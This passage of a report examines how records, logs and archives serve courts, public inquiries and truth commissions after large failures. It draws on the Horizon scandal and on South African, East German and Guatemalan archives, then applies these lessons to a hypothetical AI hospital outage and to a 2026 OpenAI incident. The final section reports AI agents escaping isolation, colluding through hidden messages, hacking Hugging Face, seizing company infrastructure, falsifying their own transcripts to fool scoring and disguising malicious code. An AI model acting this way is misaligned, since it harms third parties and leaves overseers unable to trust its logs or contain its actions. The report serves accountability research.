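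Defendants had even less chance of seeing the error log. When Seema Misra stood trial for theft in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more records about the system but never saw the log. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The log came out only after more than 500 people sued the Post Office together. Their lawyers alleged that it covered many coding errors and defects. The Post Office later stopped contending that the log had been outside its control, and said it had arranged for Fujitsu to export the contents once the log's relevance was clear. Womble Bond Dickinson's letter *Post Office Group Litigation* (2019) shows that the Post Office's solicitors were still negotiating over entries from the log in October 2019, months after the hearings had ended.

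The High Court (2019) ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the other convictions by a special Act in 2024.

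English prosecutors must give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine their own case. That duty achieves little when a supplier holds the material and the prosecutor does not ask for it. In an AI case the supplier would be the developer, and its list of known faults, test results and complaints from other customers would be the closest equivalent to the error log.

### The presumption that computers work

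Until 2000, English criminal courts could not admit a computer record as proof of what it stated unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this condition, and a presumption that computers work correctly replaced it. A defendant who can show that the software may have malfunctioned passes the burden back to whoever relies on the record (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). In the Horizon cases, subpostmasters struggled to do this because the evidence of malfunction was in Fujitsu's error log. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, argues that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice when it is unrealistic or when it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rebut it, and both were true of Horizon.

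How much the presumption itself contributed is less certain. An academic briefing, *Presumption that computers are reliable*, says the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the campaigning website Post Office Scandal, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption, but accepts that it has been said to reverse the burden of proof in effect. Civil courts never had an equivalent presumption, as Mayer Brown points out, and subpostmasters lost there as well. In 2007 the Post Office won a civil claim against Lee Castleton, who represented himself and could not prove that Horizon was at fault. Access to the records probably mattered more than the presumption.

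The presumption has survived so far. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed to abolish it and let judges require proof that a system was reliable. They withdrew the proposal after a minister offered to deal with the problem through court procedure rules, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a faulty record without proper access to the system that produced it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for May record the opposing argument that requiring proof that the computer worked whenever a case involves computer output could have severe consequences, since so many trials now include such evidence. The committee approved draft amendments for consultation, but the committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October, contain nothing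 on the subject.

A narrower rule would meet both concerns. Courts could keep trusting routine output until someone gives a reason to doubt it, but a party relying on a system's records would have to hand over the system's error logs and any reports of similar faults.

### When the evidence has gone

Courts have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

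Modern rules are less strict about lost data. In American federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it is in a lawsuit or should expect one. If it fails to, and the lost data can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to make up for the loss. But the judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the data before telling a jury to assume it would have hurt the company's case.

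The families would struggle to meet this test. The near-miss transcript was deleted on day −6, before anyone had a reason to expect a lawsuit, so the court would draw no inference from its absence. The families have a better argument about the transcripts from the night of the outage, because the repair on day 2 shows that somebody at the deployer already suspected the agent and could have switched off the automatic deletion. Failing to do so might show carelessness, but a deletion schedule that had run every day for years is poor evidence of an intention to hide anything.

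Deliberate destruction of records is easier to condemn, but only if someone discovers it. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, heard that someone had told staff to shred minutes of weekly calls about Horizon problems. He warned the Post Office in writing that it had to record and keep such material, and the Court of Appeal later saw his advice.

English judges take a stricter view when a company had a duty to create the record. In 2010 the Court of Appeal considered a claim for hearing loss against a ferry company that had breached its duty to measure the noise on its ships. The judges held that a company which makes evidence unavailable through its own breach of duty risks findings against it. A retention duty for AI logs could therefore help injured people even when a deployer disobeyed it, because a court would only have to find that the deployer should have had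 the transcripts and would no longer have to work out why they disappeared.

### Developer, deployer and hospitals

If all three were in court, each would probably blame the others. The developer would argue that its instructions told customers to keep a person in charge of changes to critical systems, and that the deployer had removed that person. The deployer would answer that the newer model took risks the old one had not taken, and that the developer had given no warning. The deployer might also argue that the hospitals should have tested fixes and kept a backup way to log in. The hospitals would reply that nobody had told them the approval step was gone.

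The court could settle much of this with ordinary paperwork. It would need the developer's instructions as they stood on day −60, since web pages change, along with the developer's notes and test results for the two versions of the model, the contracts, and any message telling hospitals about the change on day −44. The deployer's claim about the newer model would be harder to test without the original prompt.

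The technician's email is the easiest item to obtain. A company can normally withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, but that protection doesn't cover a customer's complaint, and the hospital should have its own copy. Courts may not be able to obtain the companies' internal reviews. BRG's *Investigating AI Incidents and Misconduct* (2026) advises companies to involve lawyers before collecting any data, partly because a company may have to disclose the findings of a badly structured investigation.

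Civil courts can cope with some of this confusion by dividing the damages or, in many countries, by ordering one wrongdoer to pay the full amount and leaving it to recover the rest from the others. In a criminal trial, confusion over who was at fault helps every defendant, because each can point to the others as a source of reasonable doubt.

The person whose conduct left the clearest record may then face the charges alone. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the operator. Records from the video service Hulu showed a television programme streaming on her account until about the time of the crash, although her lawyers said she was only listening to it. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

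### Whether AI breaks the link to human intent

Some defendants will argue that nobody is guilty because no human chose what the AI did. Nobody at the deployer wanted to shut down forty hospitals, and the engineer could not have predicted the exact command. Even the developer may be unable to explain the agent's behaviour, so it seems unfair to treat it as anyone's decision.

Civil courts and tribunals readily reject the argument that an AI system is a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal did so in 2024, when it ruled against Air Canada after the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt, about refunds for bereaved travellers. Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot of the conversation.

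Criminal liability does not always require intent either. Many legal systems punish gross negligence or recklessness, which depend on the risk people ignored rather than the result they wanted. Prosecutors can ask what the engineer and managers knew about the agent and what they allowed it to do. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department adopted this approach in a December 2026 memorandum.

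The objection is stronger for crimes of dishonesty. Suppose the agent had told the hospitals that it had tested the fix when it had not. If a salesman had knowingly said that, prosecutors could charge him with fraud. If the claim came only from the agent, and no employee knew of it, it may be that no person intended to deceive. The company could still owe damages, but a fraud charge would need proof that somebody had learned of the false reports and let them continue.

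Even negligence requires a foreseeable risk, so a company's first unexpected failure is the hardest to punish. After a warning, the claim that no one could have foreseen the failure is much weaker. The deployer had more than a month after the lockout on day −36 to restore the approval step. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person understood the warning and decided to carry on, and so far the only document on the subject is an email from a hospital technician.

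## What truth commissions and public inquiries would ask for

In 2020 the British government set up a public inquiry to find out why the Post Office's managers and lawyers, and the government itself as its owner, let the Horizon prosecutions go on for some fifteen years. The judges in the Horizon cases did not explain this. A public inquiry is an official investigation, often led by a judge, into a disaster or failure that matters to the whole country. Ministers can empower an inquiry to compel witnesses and documents, but it cannot legally rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

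### When trials are not enough

Truth commissions do similar work in countries coming out of war or dictatorship. *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws lessons from more than 30 of them. Governments have been most interested in them when mass prosecutions are unlikely because the courts are too weak or an amnesty protects the suspects. A commission takes statements from thousands of people and publishes a report, ideally within about two and a half years. The guide advises against starting one until the violence has ended, the authorities will support a serious inquiry and victims want a commission.

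A broad inquiry makes most sense when there are too many victims for a court to hear, when several institutions share the blame but no one person did enough to be convicted, or when the state may itself be at fault. The hospital outage meets each condition to some degree. Besides the deaths and serious injuries, an uncounted number of patients were treated late. Five health ministries had bought the service, so any of them investigating the outage alone would be investigating its own purchase.

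*Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (2005), guidelines the legal scholar Diane Orentlicher wrote for the UN, leaves individual criminal responsibility to criminal courts rather than truth commissions. Before a commission names a perpetrator, it must try to corroborate the information and let the person reply. It should also protect evidence that a later trial might need.

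### Why ordinary paperwork matters

Accident investigators can often explain a crash from the records of one aircraft and the people who built and flew it. A commission has to establish how often something happened, who authorized it, who had warned about it and who suffered, which it cannot do from even a complete file on one death.

Commissions therefore use records that clerks made for everyday reasons. The United Nations' *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2015), the archives volume in the same series as the OHCHR guide, lists police files, civil registers, land and court records, morgue and cemetery books, and the papers of campaign groups. Chile's commission compiled its list of the dead from names supplied by families, trade unions, political parties, campaign groups and the armed forces themselves. It then checked the archives of human rights organisations, which had been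 collecting cases for years.

Routine records are also hard to destroy completely. Police and military offices report to their superiors every week or month, and the sender and the recipient each have a copy. Someone who destroys the files at headquarters may not know about the copies in provincial stations.

### South Africa's destroyed files

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated abuses committed between 1960 and 1994, mostly under apartheid, the system of white minority rule. It could grant amnesty in exchange for full testimony. The law that created the commission also required it to find out which records people had destroyed to conceal abuses. It published its findings in *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of its 1998 report.

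At first, the destruction of records was routine. Guidelines signed by the Prime Minister in 1978 let heads of department destroy classified documents, although the law gave that decision to the national archives. The archives service did not learn of the guidelines until 1991.

After February 1990, when it became clear that the South African government might lose power, officials began systematically destroying records. Government lawyers advised in 1991 that "sensitive" documents did not count as archives. In March 1992 the head office of the Security Branch, the political police, told its offices to destroy all their operational records, along with any paperwork that mentioned those records. On 2 June 1993 the Cabinet approved guidelines that let every department destroy sensitive files. In July Johan Mostert, who ran the government's Security Secretariat, advised departments to destroy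 most classified papers they had received from elsewhere, and many did.

The headquarters of the National Intelligence Service alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months of 1993, partly in a steelworks furnace. The human rights lawyer Brian Currin sued the government and in September 1993 won an agreement that officials would not bypass the archives law simply because a record was classified. The government then obtained another legal opinion and continued destroying records. The new government banned all destruction of state records in November 1995, but the new intelligence agency was still destroying files a year later.

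The Commission held the Cabinet culpable for the destruction from at least 1993. It also blamed the intelligence service for drafting the guidelines, the archives service for its feeble response, and the liberation movements for failing to press the issue while negotiating the handover.

The Commission never discovered who gave the Security Branch order of March 1992 or its exact wording, probably because the order was spoken. It found no collection of records from the Civil Co-operation Bureau, a covert military unit. No records survived from an intelligence service that the government had secretly funded in KwaZulu, so the Commission had to rely on accounts from the service's former operatives. The papers that police had confiscated from anti-apartheid activists were apparently all gone. When someone has destroyed a document and every reference to it, an investigator cannot tell that it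 existed. The Commission thought the loss of state records had probably damaged its investigations more than any other single factor.

Some files survived because officials followed the ordinary rules. The prison service still had the files of its political prisoners, including Nelson Mandela's, in excellent condition. A unit of the justice department ignored the 1993 instructions and kept its case files. The investigators also recovered seven readable back-up tapes from the police database. Three police offices disobeyed the order to leave no trace and kept lists of the files they sent away for destruction, so the Commission at least knew what those files were.

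### Archives that survived

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, began destroying its files in autumn 1989 as the communist government collapsed. Staff shredded, pulped and burned documents, and tore up others by hand when they were short of time. Citizens began occupying the Stasi's offices in December, and this gradually stopped the destruction. Even so, the politicians managing the transition approved the destruction of more records in early 1990, including files of the foreign intelligence branch.

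About 111 kilometres of documents survived, according to *About the archives* by the BStU, the agency that ran the archive until 2021. More than seven million people have asked to see files, according to National Geographic's *As Germany's secret-police archive shutters, reckoning for its victims continues*. Some have used them to clear their names or find out who informed on them.

Torn records take a lot of work to repair. The German Federal Archives' *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents* reports that the Stasi left about 16,000 bags of torn paper. Staff have been piecing pages together by hand since the 1990s and have finished about 600 bags, but nobody can reconstruct the pages that were shredded. A computer project that began in 2007 cost around €6.5 million and reassembled the contents of 23 bags before the archives ended the contract.

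Guatemala's truth commission, which reported in 1999 on more than 30 years of civil war, had the right to request records from both sides. Military, intelligence and police officials told it that the files had never existed or had been destroyed. In July 2005, officials from the government's human rights office went to inspect badly stored explosives at a police compound in Guatemala City. They found about 75 million pages of National Police records, wet, mouldy and infested with rats. *The Guatemalan Police Archives* (Doyle, 2005) describes filing cabinets labelled "assassinations" and "disappeared", among other things.

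Prosecutors used the archive in 2010 to try two former policemen for the disappearance of Edgar Fernando García, a student and union leader whom police had seized in 1984. Researchers had found 667 documents about the case. The defence could have argued that they had picked the worst pages from millions, so the prosecutors asked a statistician, Daniel Guzmán, to compare them with the rest of the archive. His team had chosen documents at random, using measured coordinates within each shelf, bundle or drawer. *Speaking Stats to Justice* (2011), his article in the magazine *CHANCE*, reports that the García documents were much like the others in date, format and authorship, but that senior police units had known of about 70% of them, compared with about 30% of documents in general.

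Guzmán acknowledges that the gap is partly to be expected, because researchers had chosen the 667 documents for their content. The gap still helped show that senior officers took an unusual interest in this operation. The judges sentenced both men to 40 years and ordered prosecutors to look further up the hierarchy. A court later convicted the former head of the police. One of the documents in the case was an office memo of 17 February 1984 that showed the police and army coordinating "cleansing operations", according to *The story of one document inside the AHPN*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Guzmán worked.

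The archive was found six years after Guatemala's commission closed, too late for its report. A rescued archive also needs funding. The National Security Archive (2019), an independent research group in Washington that had helped to save the files, reported that the staff had fallen from hundreds to 35. According to the group's *Arévalo Government Slow to Reverse Cuts to AHPN Budget and Staff* (2025), a later government was slow to restore the lost staff.

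### The UN principles on archives

Under Orentlicher's principles, victims and their families have a right to know what happened, whether or not anyone goes to court. The state must therefore preserve records of human rights violations and give people access to them, even if it never sets up a commission. It should also use penalties and technical measures to stop anyone from removing, destroying, hiding or falsifying the records.

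The files must be available to victims claiming their rights, to accused people preparing their defence, and to courts and commissions. A government can refuse access on national security grounds only in exceptional circumstances. The law must provide for the restriction, the government must show that it is necessary in a democratic society to protect a legitimate security interest, and an independent court must be able to review the refusal. The South African officials who decided for themselves which papers were sensitive would have met none of these conditions.

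People named in state files may challenge what the files contain, but the archive keeps the original unchanged, adds the person's reply, and produces both documents together from then on. The same rule would suit AI incident records, because an engineer who thought a log misleading could attach an explanation and would have no excuse for editing the log itself.

The principles are guidelines for governments, and no treaty makes them binding. They also concentrate on state records, whereas private companies would hold most of the evidence about an AI disaster. The UN Human Rights Council's later *Set of general recommendations for truth commissions and archives* (2015) encourages commissions to develop policies on the records of private businesses, but gives no detail on what they should contain. It does specify that if records are at risk in their own country, a commission should keep a complete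 digital copy somewhere safe abroad.

### What an AI inquiry would need

An inquiry into how five countries came to depend on the agent would need all of the following records, though an accident investigator would not need most of them to explain why the login systems failed.

| Record | What the inquiry would want to know | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Who came to harm, including patients whom nobody has yet connected with the outage | Hospitals, ambulance services, death registries |
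| Deployment and usage figures | How many hospitals used the agent, which version they had, and how many ran it without human approval | Deployer, developer |
| Near misses | Whether the lockout on day −36 was the only warning | Hospitals, deployer, regulators |
| Lobbying and contacts with regulators | Whether anyone proposed a rule on human approval, and who argued against it | Companies, ministries, legislators |
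| Government use of AI | Why the ministries bought the service, and what checks they made first | Ministries, public auditors |

The victims are hard to count because the doctors who reviewed the notes found only the deaths that happened where they were looking. Someone whose ambulance went to a distant hospital, and who died there a week later, may not be on any list. Statisticians could estimate the total by comparing deaths during the outage with deaths in ordinary weeks, but they would need routine admission, ambulance and death records from earlier months, in a format shared by all five countries. The estimate would not identify the victims, and the inquiry needs their names to invite people to give evidence and to tell families what happened.

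Usage figures are the easiest records to keep. A monthly count of customers, model versions, installed fixes and technicians' refusals takes up almost no space and contains no patient details, so a company could keep it for decades. But a permanent archive of transcripts, with everything people typed into AI systems, would be uncomfortably close to what the Stasi collected.

A random sample, like the one from the Guatemalan archive, offers a compromise. Suppose the agent runs two million times a year and the deployer keeps one transcript in every thousand, chosen at random before anyone knows how the run will turn out. That leaves 2,000 transcripts. If the agent ignored a warning in 1% of all runs, about 20 of the saved transcripts would show it, and an inquiry could put the true rate at roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. The inquiry could then say whether the agent's behaviour on day 0 was an isolated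 event or part of a pattern. But the sample would almost certainly have missed the near miss on day −36, so the deployer would also have to keep every run that someone reported as a failure. For the transcripts it erased, it could at least keep a list with dates and customers, as those three South African police offices did for their files.

A court would ask who at the deployer read the technician's email about the near miss. An inquiry would also ask whether other hospitals had sent similar messages, and whether any regulator had received enough of them to notice a pattern. It can answer these questions only if regulators keep the reports they decided not to act on.

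Records of lobbying are the most likely to meet resistance. Suppose a ministry drafted a rule requiring human approval for changes to hospital systems, then dropped it after meeting the deployer. The inquiry would need the draft, the date of the meeting and the papers the company handed over. Lobbying is legal, and officials need to hear from the engineers who understand these systems. If every conversation required a transcript, the parties would probably switch to private phone calls or messages they later deleted. A dated note of who met whom, with any documents attached, would give the inquiry most of what it needed.

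### Whether the comparison holds

Truth commissions deal mostly with deliberate abuse by a state, while an AI disaster may involve no intent, so it would be unfair to equate a 30-day deletion schedule with South Africa's burning of state records. Orentlicher's principles cover violations of human rights and humanitarian law, so they would not directly protect the deployer's files if the outage was purely an accident.

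Inquiries need aggregate records even when no one intended the harm, because the need comes from the number of victims and institutions involved. Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, which reported in 2024, examined one such disaster. From the 1970s the National Health Service gave patients blood and blood products contaminated with HIV and hepatitis, and the inquiry put the number infected at more than 30,000. To explain why this went on for so long, the inquiry had to trace decades of official decisions and warnings. It also concluded that someone in the health department had chosen to destroy files on the delay in testing donated blood for hepatitis C.

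That destruction suggests that a reason to hide evidence can appear after an accident, even if nobody had one before. Fear of embarrassment may be reason enough. The South African intelligence service's guidelines told staff to treat information that could embarrass the government or a public figure as sensitive, and either to destroy it or to keep it where they could destroy it quickly. Ordinary deletion also destroyed records. The official who had managed those of the State Security Council, the government's top security committee, told the Commission that the gaps came mainly from routine clear-outs in the 1980s.

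Paper records gave investigators chances that digital records may not. Burning 44 tons of documents took months, which gave a lawyer time to go to court, and the Stasi's staff ran out of time with their bags of torn paper half filled. A company can erase its transcripts in seconds and leave no scraps to piece together. Digital records are also easy to copy, so a government that wanted a duplicate held elsewhere would have little excuse for not arranging one in advance.

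The objection is much weaker if a government deploys the system. If police used an AI system to choose whom to detain, and it picked out thousands of innocent people, the harm could be a human rights violation even if no official intended it. The UN principles would then apply directly, and much of the evidence might be on a contractor's servers.

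## The records available in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, outside researchers investigated a serious AI incident using the developer's own records. They had far more evidence than anyone would have in the hospital case, but still could not answer several questions that a court or public inquiry would ask.

### The incident and the agreement

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. Agents that the company meant to keep isolated reached the internet, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company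 used only internally. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Reporting laws did not clearly cover an incident during internal testing, and the investigators came at OpenAI's invitation. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

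- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the design of the test contributed

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies.

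OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June, when it says a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal services, to 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the investigators' report, describes important events before and after the period OpenAI set. Agents had begun leaving each other unauthorised messages in May, during training, and on 19 July other agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

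### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators planned one two-day visit but made three, totalling six days, and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also gave them free computing credits, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the store where the agents had left messages for one another. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and a much fuller copy of the message store, with 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. This copy arrived late on the last day of the first visit, leaving very little time to study it.

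OpenAI's staff had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators didn't know what the search had missed. After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of data to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take much longer, and chose to go ahead with the existing data as long as the report explained the data's limits.

On their second visit, in early August, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the message store and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced a quarter of them to an agent. The two sides now agreed that the transcripts covered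 only a minority of what the agents had done, and OpenAI invited the investigators back.

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message store during the period. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages and found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages, and the probable author of six more.

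The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, its report would have relied on the transcripts without warning readers that some contained false entries.

The test was possible because two records of the same events existed in different places. Nobody had designed the message store as a log, but it helped the investigators much as staff text messages helped the NTSB at Boeing's factory. A company that kept only transcripts would have had nothing to compare them with.

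### Gaps in the evidence

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but individual actions had no time stamps. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates were good enough to describe each day's events, but less reliable for establishing which agent acted first. One apparently falsified entry seemed to be older than the message store. The investigators suspect that its estimated time or position was wrong, or that the entry was genuine. A time stamp takes up only a few bytes, so recording one for each action would have required little extra storage.

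Most of the transcripts were also missing small pieces. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which wiped the latest part of the record, and some transcripts broke off early. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message store.

In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that had led the attack had stopped by then or stopped soon afterwards. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what, so they can't tell how far the attack would have gone. A record of who or what ended each run would have shown why the agents stopped.

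Falsification was a more serious problem. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that misreported what an agent had done or what resulted. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' written reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the test's automatic scoring and were not thinking of human readers. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, although they accept that a skilful enough alteration might leave no trace. Keeping logs where agents cannot access them would reduce this risk.

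OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking it.

The message store was also open to doubt. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it, and could probably have changed or deleted messages. The investigators think it unlikely that they did, because the agents had little reason to and the deletion attempts the investigators saw had failed. But the investigators could not check, because the agreed dates ended on 13 July. That end date made sense for a study of the attack on Hugging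 Face, but it excluded the 19 July transcripts, which could have shown whether one of the two main sources was intact.

The investigators had even less evidence from before 7 July. After an outage, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the affected service on 6 July, and told the investigators that this had erased the agents' earlier messages. Its technical report says that it preserved the old system's storage, so a copy of the messages may exist. The investigators saw only one transcript from the first ten days of the period, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

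The main model, which had powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, was also unavailable. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so neither the investigators nor the company's own researchers could run replays. OpenAI kept the checkpoints in restricted storage, and a later inquiry might still be able to use them. There was an obvious security reason to lock up a model that had just broken into another company, but giving a few investigators supervised access would have been much less risky than leaving it in general use.

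### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of *tokens* (words or parts of words) long. The three investigators could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they did not have time to read much of the output from some of their searches.

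One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine maintenance, and the summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

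A company could therefore keep every transcript and still leave an investigator with more than anyone can read. The investigators managed the volume only because OpenAI raised the rate limit on its model to ten times the original level and gave them a version without the filters that had interfered with hacking research. A public agency would need its own computing budget and preferably another company's model that had played no part in the incident.

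### What the investigators could not conclude

The table sets the seven agreed questions, and three that the agreement left out, against the evidence.

| Question | Record needed | What was available | What they could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | A list of every run and its model | Transcripts showing about 95% research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a few agents ran on other models |
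| What instructions did the agents have? | Original prompts; training records | Task instructions in the transcripts | Whether training had led agents to treat each other's requests as orders |
| What did they do, and in what order? | A time-stamped log of every action | Estimated times; the message store | Why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July |
| How did they reason? | Complete written reasoning; replays | Written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, mostly read by AI | Whether the AI's summaries were too charitable |
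| Did they conceal their actions? | Logs that agents cannot alter | Transcripts, about 7% with false entries | Whether subtler falsification escaped notice |
| Did they collaborate? | Messages from every channel, copied promptly | Main message store, copied on 20 July | What agents said elsewhere; whether anyone had altered the store |
| Did the test contribute? | Test materials; repeat runs with a corrected test | Test materials and transcripts | How the main model would behave in a corrected test |
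| Was there a wider pattern? | Transcripts from training and other tests | Outside the agreement | Whether similar incidents had happened |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Training data; the main model | Outside the agreement | The root cause |
| Did OpenAI respond properly? | Alerts, decision records, staff interviews | Outside the agreement | Who could have stopped the tests, and when |

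The investigators could still establish that about 1,200 agents used the message store and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a human.

The investigators found that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agreement let outsiders examine the test as a cause, but not the training, which OpenAI alone controlled.

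OpenAI examined how the research model was trained. Its technical report says that cheating became more common during training runs that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. This account is frank and may well be right, but nobody outside the company has had the data needed to check it.

### METR's list of what an investigation needs

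On 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of a proper investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least to review them in depth. The researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run automated searches over the training data to see how often similar things had happened there. For a more thorough investigation, METR suggested *ablation* tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

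Of the items on this list, the investigators got most of the transcripts, though only on the third visit, and some of the interviews. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model that had done most of the damage, and they had no access to training data. METR had estimated that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and had written that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the second description.

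METR's list mostly covers why a model misbehaved, which is roughly what an accident investigator would ask. A court or public inquiry would need to know more about the people involved. OpenAI says a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the outage, the company found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not at the time grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

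These warnings resemble the lockout on day −36 in the hospital case. To decide whether OpenAI was careless, a court would want to see the alert of 27 June, the on-call team's advice and the approval to restart testing, with the names of those involved. OpenAI's published account gives the sequence of events but not the names, and the agreement with METR put OpenAI's response to the incident off limits.

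### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for the general terms of the agreement. To protect its intellectual property, it limited direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning to thirty. The private report had contained more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. Its comments led the investigators to correct errors and to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

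Critics argue that no inquiry can be independent on these terms. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, points out that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers care about intellectual property too. The NTSB decides what to investigate and can exclude a company from an investigation, whereas OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, picked the first sets of evidence and could edit the result. It could also decline to invite anyone next time.

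Wijk and colleagues write that harsh treatment might discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. Their report states that, apart from the cuts it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. They also praise the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way, and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

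OpenAI gave reasons for several of the limits, including the dates, the time needed to assemble more data, and the need to protect its intellectual property. It describes the investigators' report as independent and says it also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

The published report partly supports METR's side. It includes a long list of weaknesses in the evidence and the finding about falsified transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. A company set on hiding embarrassing facts could probably have kept much of that out. If the investigators had refused the terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's version. The agreement limited the inquiry more than the redactions did, because it kept the investigators away from whole subjects, including the training data and the records of 19 July. They could report that a passage had been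 redacted, but not what they would have found in that material.

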